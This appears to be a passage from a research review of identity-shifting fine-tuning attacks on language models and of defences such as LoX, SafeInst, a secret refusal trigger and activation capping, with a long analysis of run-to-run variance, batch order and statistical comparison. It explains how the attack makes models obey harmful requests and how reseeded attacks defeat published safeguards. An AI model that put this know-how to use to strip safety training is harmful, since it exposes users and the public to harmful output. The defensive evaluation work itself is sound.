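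Lu and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, activation capping, on two of the models. At selected layers, it replaces the activations *h* with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where *v* is the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and *τ* is a lower limit taken from the models' usual range. If the activations lie too far from the assistant end, this moves them back to the limit, and otherwise it leaves them alone. Capping reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' performance on tests of ability.

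These experiments changed the character through prompts and left the weights alone, so they are more relevant to the prompt-only identity shift than to fine-tuning. Distance from the default assistant is also an imperfect guide to harm. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. An absolutely obedient agent might be close to the default assistant, which is also helpful and follows instructions. If so, capping would do little.

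Two fine-tuning studies suggest that character and refusal can change separately. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured how training on computer code moved Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct along two directions, one for refusal and one for a misaligned persona. Insecure code moved the model far along the persona direction. Secure code hardly moved it along that direction but pushed it further away from refusal than insecure code did. In *Objective Matters* (2026), one training method made a model more resistant to attack, but the model still drifted towards unpleasant personality traits about as much as under ordinary fine-tuning. Neither study measured obedience, so both could have missed a shift towards an obedient character.

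Some results test the two readings more directly. If the model obeyed only while playing the new character, removing the system prompt that announces the character should bring back many refusals. When Leong and colleagues removed that prompt, the answers stayed about as harmful. The character reading fits this result only if fine-tuning has made the obedient character the new default. The form reading predicts it directly, as long as the model has learned to use the opening everywhere.

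The character reading also implies that the order of the ten examples should hardly matter, because reordering them does not change how they describe the model. Shuffling them weakens the attack, so Xie and colleagues doubt that identity explains the original result. They allow that less capable models may respond to the message of obedience itself. Yoon and colleagues built a version without self-descriptions that still worked to a degree, but it kept the identity prompt.

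The success of restraining the first five tokens supports the form reading less than it seems to, because the fixed opening in the original examples also contains the new name and a promise to obey. A procedure that stops the model from learning the opening may also stop it from learning much of the character.

These results favour the form of the answer as at least the larger part of the explanation. Two experiments that none of these studies ran would test this more directly. One is to apply activation capping to a model after identity-shifting fine-tuning. This should restore safe behaviour if the model has moved away from its default character, but do little if it has only learned a new opening. The other is to train one model on the new identity without a fixed opening and another on the opening without a new identity.

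## Why repeated runs of the same attack give different results

Five things can vary randomly between runs of the attack: the order of the training examples, other random choices in training, the sampling of the model's answers, the judge's scoring and the choice of test requests. The training choices change the fine-tuned model, so they can raise or lower its compliance with all the requests at once. Sampling, judging and the choice of requests mostly act on one request at a time, so much of their effect cancels out over 100 requests. A spread as wide as 12% to 77% must therefore come mainly from random variation in training.

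### The order of the examples

Fine-tuning updates the model's weights once per batch of examples, so whether the order of the examples matters depends on the batch size.

Take two examples, A and B. Let *g_A(θ)* be the change that would make A's answer more probable when the weights are *θ*, and let *η* be the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If both examples are in one batch, the new weights are

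θ_new = θ + η · [g_A(θ) + g_B(θ)] / 2

Swapping A and B leaves the sum unchanged. If each example has its own batch and A comes first, there are two updates:

θ₁ = θ + η · g_A(θ)

θ₂ = θ₁ + η · g_B(θ₁)

The procedure calculates B's change from weights that A has already altered, so starting with B would give slightly different final weights. The difference is tiny for a single pair but can build up over many updates.

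The original attack on Llama-2 put all ten examples in one batch, so shuffling them should make no difference beyond rounding errors. Perin and colleagues used two batches of five per epoch, so shuffling matters only by changing which five examples come first. There are 252 ways to choose those five, and only two of them put the five self-descriptions in one batch and the five everyday requests in the other, as the original order does.

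To test the effect of order, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on the ten examples in their original order, then shuffled the examples and fine-tuned the model again. Shuffling reduced the success rate from 78% to as low as 8%. They do not report how many orders they tried, so it is unclear how unusual the 8% was. In their main results, the shuffled attack succeeded 50% of the time on the same model, though on a larger set of requests. The effect of shuffling therefore seems to depend heavily on the particular order.

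The paper gives conflicting batch sizes. It describes the settings as the same as in the original attack, which would mean one batch of ten, but an appendix gives a batch size of 1 for all models. A batch size of 1 would explain how order could matter, whereas order could not matter with a single batch of ten, and the 70-point drop would need another cause, such as ordinary variation between runs. The appendix mainly describes settings for a different attack that the paper introduces, so it may not apply to the shuffling test.

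Xie and colleagues think the attack depends on the first five answers being nearly identical, because the repetition makes the model overfit early in training. The attack also weakened sharply when they reworded those answers to be less alike. This fits their explanation, but they report no measure of spread for any of these tests. Repeating each order with several seeds would show how much of the drop comes from the order itself.

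### Other random choices in training

Besides the order of the examples, a seed can control the random starting values of some of the extra weights that LoRA trains. It can also control dropout, which some training procedures use to switch off randomly chosen parts of the model during each update. Even two runs with the same seed can differ slightly, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round the total differently.

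Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much the seed matters in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from Alpaca and the same number from Dolly, a similar public collection. They repeated every training run with five seeds and tested the model on 440 harmful requests after each of five epochs. The largest gap between seeds came after four epochs on Dolly, when the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another.

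This nine-point gap slightly overstates the effect of the seed. It is the widest among 20 combinations of model, data and epoch, and it includes some sampling variation because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 requests and a success rate near 78%, sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of at most two points. The seeds still gave different scores at a temperature of 0, which removes sampling variation.

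Differences of this size can change a study's conclusion. On average, the fine-tuned Llama models complied more often at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped considerably. A researcher who had trained only one model could have found the opposite.

Fraser and colleagues also trained five versions of GPT-4o mini on Alpaca through OpenAI's service, and the results again varied widely between seeds. On average, these models were safer than the original, probably because OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning. Those hidden steps make it hard to tell how much of the variation came from training.

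### When a new seed defeats a defence

The random seed can affect whether a defence appears to work. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran published tests of two defences designed to survive fine-tuning. Neither test used identity shifting, but as in tests that do, researchers attacked a defended model by fine-tuning it and then measured what it would do.

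The first defence, RepNoise, trains a model so that its activations for harmful material resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their test code did not shuffle the examples and always chose the most probable token, so every run gave the same result.

Qi, Wei and colleagues kept the developers' defended model, data, code and scoring, but switched shuffling on and ran the attack with five seeds. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as Llama-2-7B-Chat without the defence. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones, and switching shuffling off again reproduced them. The original measurements were therefore correct, but because the random choices had been fixed, they captured only one of many possible outcomes.

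The other defence, Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), removes knowledge related to biological weapons from a model and is meant to stop an attacker from restoring it. The test uses four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The defended version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about that before any attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues later repeated three of the original paper's attacks. According to that paper, two of them had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%.

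When Qi, Wei and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds, the best run of each exceeded 60% accuracy, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. These best runs show what an attacker could achieve by trying repeatedly and keeping the most successful model; the average run did less damage. The published figures again lay within the range of the reruns.

### Sampling, judging and the choice of requests

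At any temperature above 0, a model can answer the same request differently each time. Fraser and colleagues twice sent one fine-tuned Llama model the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students. It scolded the user once and wrote the abuse the other time. They also ran the full set of requests on the same models five times. The fine-tuned models generally varied more between runs than the original models did, enough that one lucky or unlucky run could affect a researcher's interpretation.

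Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured this variation request by request. To study whether prompts that jailbreak one model also work on others, they collected ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from 20 open models. A judge scored every answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). For most prompts, all ten scores were the same, but the highest and lowest differed by 0.75 or more for about a quarter of prompts, and by the full 1 point for nearly one in five.

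One answer is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles a particular request, but the effect on an overall success rate is small. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests succeed or fail like coin tosses and the other 80 always turn out the same way. The standard deviation of the number of successes is then

√(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2

or 2.2 percentage points. If all 100 requests behaved like independent coin tosses, it would be 5 points. Sampling cannot explain the spread in the LoX results in any case, because Perin and colleagues always had the model choose the most probable token.

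The judge also adds some variation. Perin and colleagues note that one of their procedures is not fully repeatable because a GPT model does the scoring. Setting a GPT judge's temperature to 0 may not completely remove this variation, since Angell and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 gave varying answers even at that setting. Fraser and colleagues ran a downloaded judge model at a temperature of 0, which should remove most of it.

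Perin and colleagues also give two sets of figures for what appears to be the same experiment, in which they fine-tuned undefended models on school mathematics. The success rate for one model is 11% in the main results and 15% in an appendix, and for another it is 47% and 53%. They do not explain the differences, which could come from a second round of scoring or a second training run.

Random scoring errors could easily explain a gap of a few points, but not one of 65, because the judge would have to change its verdict on at least 65 of the same 100 answers to turn a 12% success rate into 77%. A judge that is consistently too lenient or too strict distorts every run in the same direction, so repeating the attack does not reveal the error.

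The test requests are also only a selection from everything an attacker might ask. Runs within a study normally share one list, so the choice of requests can make results differ between studies but not between those runs. Fraser and colleagues had to cut their list from 440 requests to 430 partway through the GPT-4o mini tests, dropping ten on political topics after OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material. A cut of that size can change a success rate by at most 2.3 percentage points, but replacing the whole list could change it much more.

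### Why identity shifting may be especially unstable

No study has established why the results of identity shifting vary so much between runs. One hypothesis is that the attack makes very few training updates, so each has a large influence, and that it leaves some models near the boundary between refusing and complying. Small differences in training could then determine whether a model refuses or complies.

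The number of updates is small. Perin and colleagues trained on ten examples for ten epochs in batches of five, which makes 20 updates, and the original attack on Llama-2 made at most ten. The models with the nine-point gap in the study by Fraser and colleagues went through about 900. With only 20 updates, later batches have little chance to correct the effects of an unusual grouping of examples near the start.

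A small number of updates cannot fully explain the variation, though, because the attacks on TAR made 1,000 updates each and still gave very different results. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that the first few updates in those attacks were extremely large and that the training error jumped at the same point. They suspect that these updates damaged the model by changing its weights too much. Early updates may therefore affect the results more than the length of training does.

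The idea of a boundary comes from a map in the LoX paper, which Perin and colleagues call a safety landscape. They changed the weights of a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B model along two directions and measured the success rate at many points:

F(α, β) = ASR(θ_aligned + α · d₁ + β · d₂)

Here *θ_aligned* is the weights after safety tuning, *d₁* is the direction in which LoX moves them, and *d₂* is the average direction in which fine-tuning moves them, adjusted to be at right angles to *d₁*. *α* and *β* set how far the weights move in each direction. Without LoX, the model lay in a "narrow valley" of low success rates, and ordinary fine-tuning could push it out. LoX moved it to a flatter area further from the edge.

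This map is indirect evidence for the hypothesis, because Perin and colleagues drew it for fine-tuning on Alpaca and on school mathematics, not for identity shifting, and it shows only two of the billions of directions in which the weights can move. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* that small shifts in a model's activations can turn refusals into compliance, which adds some indirect support.

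Success rates varied more between runs for the model with LoX than for the undefended model, with standard deviations of 32.7 and 6 points, even though the model with LoX started in the flatter area of the map. The hypothesis can explain this if the variation depends on where the model ends up after the attack. The undefended model starts near the boundary, so every run may carry it well past. The model with LoX starts further away, so the same attack may carry it only about as far as the boundary, where small differences between runs have large effects.

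An invented example shows how small those differences could be. The margin for a request is the logit of an agreeing first word minus the logit of a refusing one. A model that always picks the more probable word agrees when the margin is above 0. The example assumes that margins across requests follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that every agreeing answer counts as a success.

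| Average margin | Success rate |
|---|---|
| −1.17 | 12% |
| −0.31 | 38% |
| +0.74 | 77% |

A difference of less than 2 in the average margin is then enough to produce all three LoX results. The attack can move the margin by much more, since the logit changes that Leong and colleagues measured add up to a shift of about 8 towards agreement. In this example, runs that differed by only a quarter of the attack's total effect could make the defence look either strong or weak. If the margins varied more from request to request, runs would have to differ by more to produce the same spread.

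The evidence on whether models near the boundary vary more is mixed. Xie and colleagues tested another attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time, and its success rate varied by only a few points when they changed its training data, though they adjusted the length of training to get comparable results. The hypothesis predicts this for an attack that moves a model well past the boundary. But one variant of LoX averaged 51% over three runs with a standard deviation of only 4 points. Results can therefore be stable even when the success rate is middling, perhaps because some models consistently comply with certain kinds of request and refuse others.

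Measuring the margins after each run would be a better test than comparing success rates. If the hypothesis is right, many requests should have margins near 0, and a new seed should shift most of those margins in the same direction. If each seed changes a different, unrelated set of answers, the variation must have another cause.

### Why more requests cannot replace more runs

A simple statistical model separates the sources of chance by expressing each outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, as the sum of four parts: the overall success rate, an effect of the run, an effect of the request, and a residual specific to one answer in one run. The residual includes sampling, random judging errors and any unusual weakness of one fine-tuned model on one request.

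If *R* independent runs all use the same *n* requests, and the requests are a random sample of those that matter, the variance of the average success rate is

Var(mean ASR) = σ²_run / R + σ²_request / n + σ²_residual / (R · n)

The run variance, *σ²_run*, measures how much the overall compliance rate varies between fine-tuned models, and the request variance, *σ²_request*, measures how much the success rate varies between requests. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the average over an unlimited number of runs and requests.

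Testing more requests does not reduce the run term, because all the answers in a run come from the same fine-tuned model, and the request term stays the same however many runs repeat the same list. If a researcher cares only about the requests on that list, only the run term remains.

For LoX, the average success rate was about 42% on 100 requests. The variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability 0.42 and 0 otherwise is 0.42 × 0.58, or about 0.244. Differences between requests can account for no more than all of this, so their contribution to the standard error is at most

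√(0.244 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or about 5 percentage points. The contribution of the runs is much larger:

32.7 / √3 ≈ 18.9

The observed deviation of 32.7 already includes the residual because sampling, scoring and other chance effects on single answers would have added to the differences between the three success rates. Combining the two contributions gives a standard error of at most √(18.9² + 4.9²), or 19.5 points. The table shows how this standard error would change with other numbers of runs and requests if the run-to-run deviation stayed at 32.7.

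| Runs | Requests per run | Total answers | Standard error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 33.1 points |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 32.8 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 32.7 points |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 19.5 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 18.9 points |

For the same 300 answers, three runs of 100 requests give a far more precise average than one run of 300. Even putting 10,000 requests to a single fine-tuned model would barely reduce the standard error. Treating the 300 LoX answers as independent would give a standard error of less than 3 points, which is far too small.

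In the checklist attached to their paper, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no error bars, but point out that they used 520 harmful questions. Using that many questions limits the uncertainty from the choice of questions to about 2.2 points. It doesn't measure how much the result would change if they fine-tuned the model again, and their own shuffling test suggests that this change could be many times larger.

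## Comparing defences when each has been run three times

Most published tests of defences against identity shifting give a single success rate for each setting. Perin and colleagues attacked each version of their models three times, which is enough to show how much a comparison based on one run can mislead.

### Adding refusals to the training data

The simplest defence is to mix safety examples, which pair harmful questions with refusals, into the customer's training data. In a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo from the paper that introduced the attack, three safety examples reduced the success rate after ten epochs from 87.3% to 43.3%. Five examples reduced it to 40.0%, and ten examples reduced it to 13.0%.

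The model gave only 11 fewer harmful answers out of 330 with five safety examples than with three, and its average harmfulness score was slightly higher, at 3.06 rather than 3.00. These results therefore don't show that five examples work better. The drop with ten examples is much larger, but refusals then made up half of the training data. Even with ten, the model was less safe than before the attack, when none of its answers scored 5.

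SafeInst, which Perin and colleagues compared with LoX, also mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. Adding one safety example to the ten identity examples reduced the average success rate on their Llama-2-7B model from 84.3% to 14%. Against 100 openly harmful examples, three safety examples reduced the rate only from 63% to 57%, possibly because they made up a smaller proportion of the data. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding ten safety examples to 100 harmful ones reduced the success rate only from 91.8% to 72.1%, while adding 100 reduced it to 23.0%.

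Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, tried to make a small number of safety examples more effective. Their method borrows from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger appears. Here the vendor plants a trigger that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The vendor puts a secret string of 150 random tokens at the start of each safety example, adds these examples to the customer's data and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. The model learns to associate the string with refusals. After deployment, the vendor silently puts the same string at the start of every conversation.

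The method reduced the success rate of identity shifting from 89.45% to 0.36% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 48.72% to 4.7% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each figure is a single result on 275 requests, so 0.36% represents one answer. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusal wording, which includes "illegal" and "unethical". A harmful answer containing either word would therefore count as a refusal. This makes the 0.36% hard to compare with a rate from a judge that reads the whole answer.

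The results also don't show how much the secret string contributes against identity shifting. For openly harmful training data, Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With eleven ordinary safety examples, the attack success rate was 34.91%, and adding the string to the same examples lowered it to 3.64%. When they trained with the string but omitted it from the conversation, the rate was 26.18%, so much of the reduction depended on the string. They did not test ordinary safety examples without the string against identity shifting, and those examples alone might have achieved a large part of the reduction there.

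The defence reduced the models' general ability only slightly. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the attack lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 82.49% to 68.23%, and the defended model scored 65.24%. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 51.19% before the attack, 50.68% after it and 49.32% with the defence.

### Changing the training or repairing the model afterwards

A vendor can also change the training procedure. Restraining changes to the first five tokens, for instance, kept success rates below 10%. Qi, Panda and colleagues report these rates as averages "over 3 rounds", with standard deviations of 0.1 points for the defended Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.7 for the defended Gemma. A deviation of 0.1 means the three rounds differed by about one answer in 330.

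Such a small spread would be surprising across three separate fine-tuning runs, so each round may have been a new set of answers from one fine-tuned model. The same table gives spreads for models that had received no fine-tuning, such as 1.5% with a deviation of 0.2, and that variation must come from sampling the answers or scoring them. For a prompt-based attack elsewhere in the paper, "three runs" means the three most successful of ten attempts, which Qi, Panda and colleagues averaged.

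A stronger restraint protects the model better but can stop it from learning anything useful. When Qi, Panda and colleagues applied the strong setting to every token, the attack succeeded only 3.4% of the time. But fine-tuning the model on school mathematics with that setting gave 2.1% accuracy, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that gives harmful training examples less weight instead of restraining tokens. The test put an identity-shifting prompt before every example in datasets with different shares of harmful material. As that share rose from 10% to 80%, the harmful score, for which lower is better, stayed between 1.5 and 1.7. With Booster, a defence that prepares a model by simulating a harmful training step, the score rose from 16.2 to 77.4. Each score is a single figure,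 and the test combined identity shifting with openly harmful training. The original identity examples contain nothing openly harmful, so a method that works by finding harmful examples might do less well against them.

The last option is to repair the model after the attack. *Safety at One Shot* does this by training the model for ten more epochs on one harmful question and a refusal, which an algorithm selected from 256 candidates. After the repair, the success rate was 0.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, 15.5% on Mistral-7B and 9.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, all lower than before the attack. The paper again gives one result per model.

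### How LoX strengthens safety tuning

LoX needs no training at all. A developer applies it once, after safety tuning and before releasing the model. It starts from two sets of weights, one from before safety tuning and one from after, and changes each weight matrix (a rectangular table of weights) according to

W_LoX = W_base + ΔW_align + α · Proj_k(ΔW_align)

*W_base* is the matrix before safety tuning, and *ΔW_align* is the change that safety tuning made to it, so the first two terms add up to the ordinary safety-tuned matrix. The third term adds more of the most important part of that change. *Proj_k* selects this part, and *α* sets how much to add.

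Perin and colleagues find the important part using singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. Each piece changes the weights in one direction. *Proj_k* keeps the *k* largest pieces and discards the rest. If a change had only two pieces, of sizes 3 and 1, LoX with *k* = 1 and *α* = 1.25 would enlarge the first to 3 + 1.25 × 3 = 6.75 and leave the second at 1.

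They chose *k* by adding the largest pieces back to the original model, a few at a time, until its success rate without any attack came within one percentage point of the safety-tuned model's. This took six pieces out of thousands for the main Llama-2-7B model and three for the other models.

The reason for strengthening these directions comes from a measurement of what fine-tuning does to them. Perin and colleagues calculated

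R = ‖Proj_k(ΔW)‖ / ‖ΔW‖

where *ΔW* is the total change from the original model and the double bars stand for the size of a matrix. *R* is close to 1 if nearly all of the change lies in the main safety directions. They fine-tuned several versions of Llama-2-7B on school mathematics and compared *R* before and after, using the ten largest directions. In the version with the most safety tuning (65,600 examples), *R* fell from 0.387 to 0.218. In the version with the least (22,500 examples), it fell further, from 0.431 to 0.170, and that version also lost more of its safety.

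With LoX, *R* was higher after fine-tuning and attack success rates were lower on all five datasets tested. The LoX paper takes this as a sign that the higher *R* causes the improvement. But LoX enlarges exactly the directions that *R* measures, so *R* would probably rise whether or not the model became safer.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, survey fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning, including LoX. They tested six of these, but not LoX, by training the defended models on openly harmful data. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful after training than at release.

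The table lists the results for identity shifting. Figures are comparable only within a row, except that SafeInst and LoX can also be compared with each other because Perin and colleagues tested them in the same way.

| Defence | Model | Undefended | Defended | Evidence behind each figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten safety examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.3% | 13.0% | One result |
| Secret string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 89.45% | 0.36% | One result |
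| Secret string | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48.72% | 4.7% | One result |
| Restrained first tokens | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 79.5% | 8.1% | Three rounds, perhaps of answering only |
| Restrained first tokens | Gemma | 83.6% | 9.1% | Three rounds, perhaps of answering only |
| Repair with one example | Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 0.0% | One result |
| Repair with one example | Mistral-7B | 81.8% | 15.5% | One result |
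| Repair with one example | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 9.7% | One result |
| SafeInst | Llama-2-7B, own safety tuning | 84.3% | 14.0% | Three runs, all published |
| LoX | Llama-2-7B, own safety tuning | 84.3% | 42.3% | Three runs, all published |

### Pairing the runs

On the main Llama-2-7B model, the three runs gave attack success rates of 85%, 78% and 90% without a defence; 12%, 38% and 77% with LoX; and 23%, 10% and 9% with SafeInst. A study with one run per condition would have compared one undefended result with one LoX result. The published tables do not match runs across conditions, for instance by shared seed, so each of the nine possible pairs is equally reasonable.

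LoX's apparent benefit in each pairing is the undefended success rate minus the rate with LoX, in percentage points.

| | LoX run: 12% | LoX run: 38% | LoX run: 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended run: 85% | 73 | 47 | 8 |
| Undefended run: 78% | 66 | 40 | 1 |
| Undefended run: 90% | 78 | 52 | 13 |

The nine differences average 42 points, the same as the difference between the two means. A study with one run of each could have reported a benefit as small as 1 point or as large as 78. Most of this range comes from variation between the LoX runs, which can change the result by up to 65 points, compared with at most 12 for the undefended runs.

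LoX comes out ahead in all nine pairings, but in one of them the two runs differ by only one answer out of 100. The nine pairings also reuse the same six runs, so they are much weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would be. LoX's average is sensitive to individual runs, and leaving one out would change it from 42.3% to 25%, 44.5% or 57.5%, depending on the run.

SafeInst's benefit over no defence is steadier, ranging from 55 to 81 points and averaging about 70. The average attack success rate is 28 points lower with SafeInst than with LoX, and SafeInst has the lower rate in eight of the nine pairings of runs. The ninth pairs LoX's best run (12%) with SafeInst's worst (23%), which makes LoX look better by 11 points. Pairing LoX's worst run with SafeInst's best makes SafeInst look better by 68. A researcher with one run of each would therefore probably have ranked the two correctly,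 but could have got the size of the difference badly wrong.

When only the attacker's best of three runs is counted, LoX reduced the success rate on this model from 90% to 77%, and SafeInst reduced it to 23%. By this measure, LoX's benefit is 13 percentage points instead of 42.

These comparisons are possible only because Perin and colleagues published every identity-shifting run, including several that make their own method look bad. They say they averaged three runs because they had seen how much the success rates varied. For the other attacks in their main table, they give one figure each. Many papers give readers even less information. For example, the main table in *From Shallow to Deep* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers prompt-based attacks, and most of its results for rival defences come from earlier papers.

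The same problem arises in research on other fine-tuning attacks. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained and tested one version of a defence twice, and the defence scored 72.0 for overall resilience in one run and 81.0 in the other. A rival defence scored 82.0, so it would look clearly better against the first result and about equal against the second. Part of the gap between the two runs comes from a refusal test with only ten prompts, where two answers changed the refusal rate by 20 points.

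### Results on the other models

Perin and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Llama-2-7B model with less safety tuning and on two versions of Mistral-7B. The table lists every run. A negative benefit means the attack success rate was higher with LoX than without it.

| Model and number of safety-tuning examples | Undefended runs | Runs with LoX | Means | Benefit of LoX across pairings | Pairings that favour LoX |
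|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 | 85, 78, 90 | 12, 38, 77 | 84.3% and 42.3% | 1 to 78 points | 9 of 9 |
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 | 65, 65, 78 | 85, 72, 87 | 69.3% and 81.3% | −22 to 6 points | 1 of 9 |
| Mistral-7B, 22,500 | 60, 33, 52 | 38, 10, 0 | 48.3% and 16.0% | −5 to 60 points | 8 of 9 |
| Mistral-7B, 65,600 | 68, 0, 42 | 0, 3, 7 | 36.7% and 3.3% | −7 to 68 points | 6 of 9, with one tie |

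On the Llama-2 model with 22,500 safety-tuning examples, LoX seems to have made the attack more successful, raising the average success rate by 12 points. But one of the nine possible pairings of a run without LoX and a run with it (78% and 72%) would have suggested a small benefit. The weakness may be specific to identity shifting, because LoX protected the same model against other kinds of fine-tuning. It reduced the success rate from 47% to 13% after training on school mathematics, and from 69% to 56% after training on Alpaca.

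Perin and colleagues suggest that LoX works better on models with more safety tuning. The results for the two Llama-2 models fit this well. The Mistral results provide little evidence for it, since the average benefit was 32 points with 22,500 examples and 33 with 65,600. Perin and colleagues also used a much lower *α* on the second Mistral model (0.5 instead of 1.25), so the amount of safety tuning was not the only difference.

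An undefended model can vary just as much from run to run as a defended one. On the undefended Mistral model with 65,600 examples, the attack succeeded on 68% of requests in one run, 42% in another and none in the third. The standard deviation was 34.3 points, compared with 3.5 for the same model with LoX. The instability on the main Llama-2 model is therefore not simply a side effect of LoX. A researcher who had seen only the third undefended Mistral run might have concluded that the model needed no defence. Comparing that run with each of the three LoX runs gives one tie and two apparent losses for LoX, although LoX reduced the average success rate by 33 points.

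### How the settings affect the comparison

Perin and colleagues also tried 15 combinations of *k* and *α* on the main Llama-2 model, again with three runs each. The table shows the average success rates. Without LoX, the average was 84.3%.

| Directions strengthened (*k*) | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.75 | *α* = 1 | *α* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97.7% | 93.7% | 46.7% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 77.0% | 54.7% | 7.3% | 37.7% |
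| 500 | 69.3% | 49.7% | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| All | 51.0% | 85.7% | 84.7% | Not tested |

The most surprising result is in the first cell, where six directions and an *α* of 0.5 gave 98%, 98% and 97% across the three runs. The model did worse than the undefended one in all nine pairings of runs. Applying LoX weakly therefore appears to be worse than not applying it, at least with six directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that strengthening the main safety directions is protective in itself, because a weak application strengthens them too.

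More strength does not always help either. With 100 directions, raising *α* from 1 to 1.25 increased the average attack success rate from 7.3% to 37.7%, and the rate was higher in all nine pairings. Perin and colleagues do not explain these reversals, but they note that strengthening a limited number of directions gave better results than strengthening all of them, as the table shows.

The choice of setting could also change which defence does better. With 100 directions and an *α* of 1, the attack success rates against LoX were 12%, 5% and 5% across the three runs. The average of 7.3% is below SafeInst's 14%, and LoX had the lower rate in seven of the nine pairings of runs. LoX lost eight of the nine in the headline setting, which used six directions and an *α* of 1.25.

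That does not establish that LoX can beat SafeInst. The lowest of 15 averages is probably partly due to luck, and SafeInst had no similar search for its best settings. The three LoX runs are close together, which is encouraging, but a fair test would fix this setting in advance and run the attack again. Perin and colleagues instead chose their headline value of *k* using a rule that depends only on the model before the attack.

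A search with one run per setting would have been even less reliable. The headline setting would have tied for best of the 15 on the first run, ranked fourth on the second and ninth on the third. A developer tuning LoX on a single run could easily have rejected the setting that the paper recommends, or chosen it for the wrong reason.

### What LoX costs in usefulness

LoX makes the models somewhat less helpful even before any attack. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main Llama-2 model's helpfulness fell from 2.08 to 1.79, and that of the version with less safety tuning fell from 1.36 to 1.18. Scores for clarity, factual accuracy and depth also fell, while engagement barely changed. Both models' helpfulness scores were already low without LoX, so they had little room to fall.

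Strengthening every direction did more damage, reducing the main model's helpfulness to 1.53 at an *α* of 1.25. Perin and colleagues considered that model broken and left it out of their attack tests, so the table of settings has an empty cell.

With six directions and an *α* of 1.25, the model refused harmful requests in a few words, such as "No such thing." At 1.5, its answers became nonsensical. It answered a request about identity theft with "Your post will be checked for soreness". Helpfulness at that setting averaged 1.63, close to the 1.79 at the headline setting, so an average score may not clearly show that a model has started to produce nonsense. The second Mistral model gave nonsensical answers above an *α* of 0.5, so a setting that is safe for one model can be too strong for another.

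The loss of helpfulness may not last once a customer fine-tunes the model. After training on Dolly, the main Llama-2 model scored 2.23 for helpfulness with LoX, 2.07 without a defence and 1.94 with SafeInst. After training on school mathematics, its accuracy was 36.47% with LoX and 37.07% without it.

Perin and colleagues give no such scores for models that have been through the identity-shifting attack, so it is unclear whether the very low success rates on Mistral, including 0% in one undefended run, reflect refusals or broken models. Testing those fine-tuned models on ordinary requests would help to settle this.

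## What to hold equal before comparing two defences

On the main Llama-2 model in the LoX tests, the attack succeeded an average of 14% of the time with SafeInst and 42.3% with LoX. On this evidence, SafeInst is the better choice for a vendor that runs the fine-tuning itself. LoX is better if the attacker has downloaded the weights, because the attacker can leave SafeInst's refusals out of the training data. Which defence is better therefore depends on what the comparison is meant to estimate (the target quantity).

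Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make success rates comparable. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing. In their example, a medical trial fails this condition by comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would not make that comparison fair. The second, measurement validity, requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately.

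Their framework leaves out fine-tuning attacks, but both of its conditions still apply here because they concern how a number relates to the thing it measures, which does not depend on how an attack works. The quantity being measured does change, however. A prompt-based attack leaves the model as it is, so the randomness comes from the requests and the answers. Fine-tuning produces a different model in every run, so a researcher must also decide whether to compare defences on the average of those models or only on the one an attacker would keep.

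### The average run and the attacker's best run

If *A* is the success rate of one run and *E* stands for the average over unlimited repetitions, the two main candidates are

average run: E[A]

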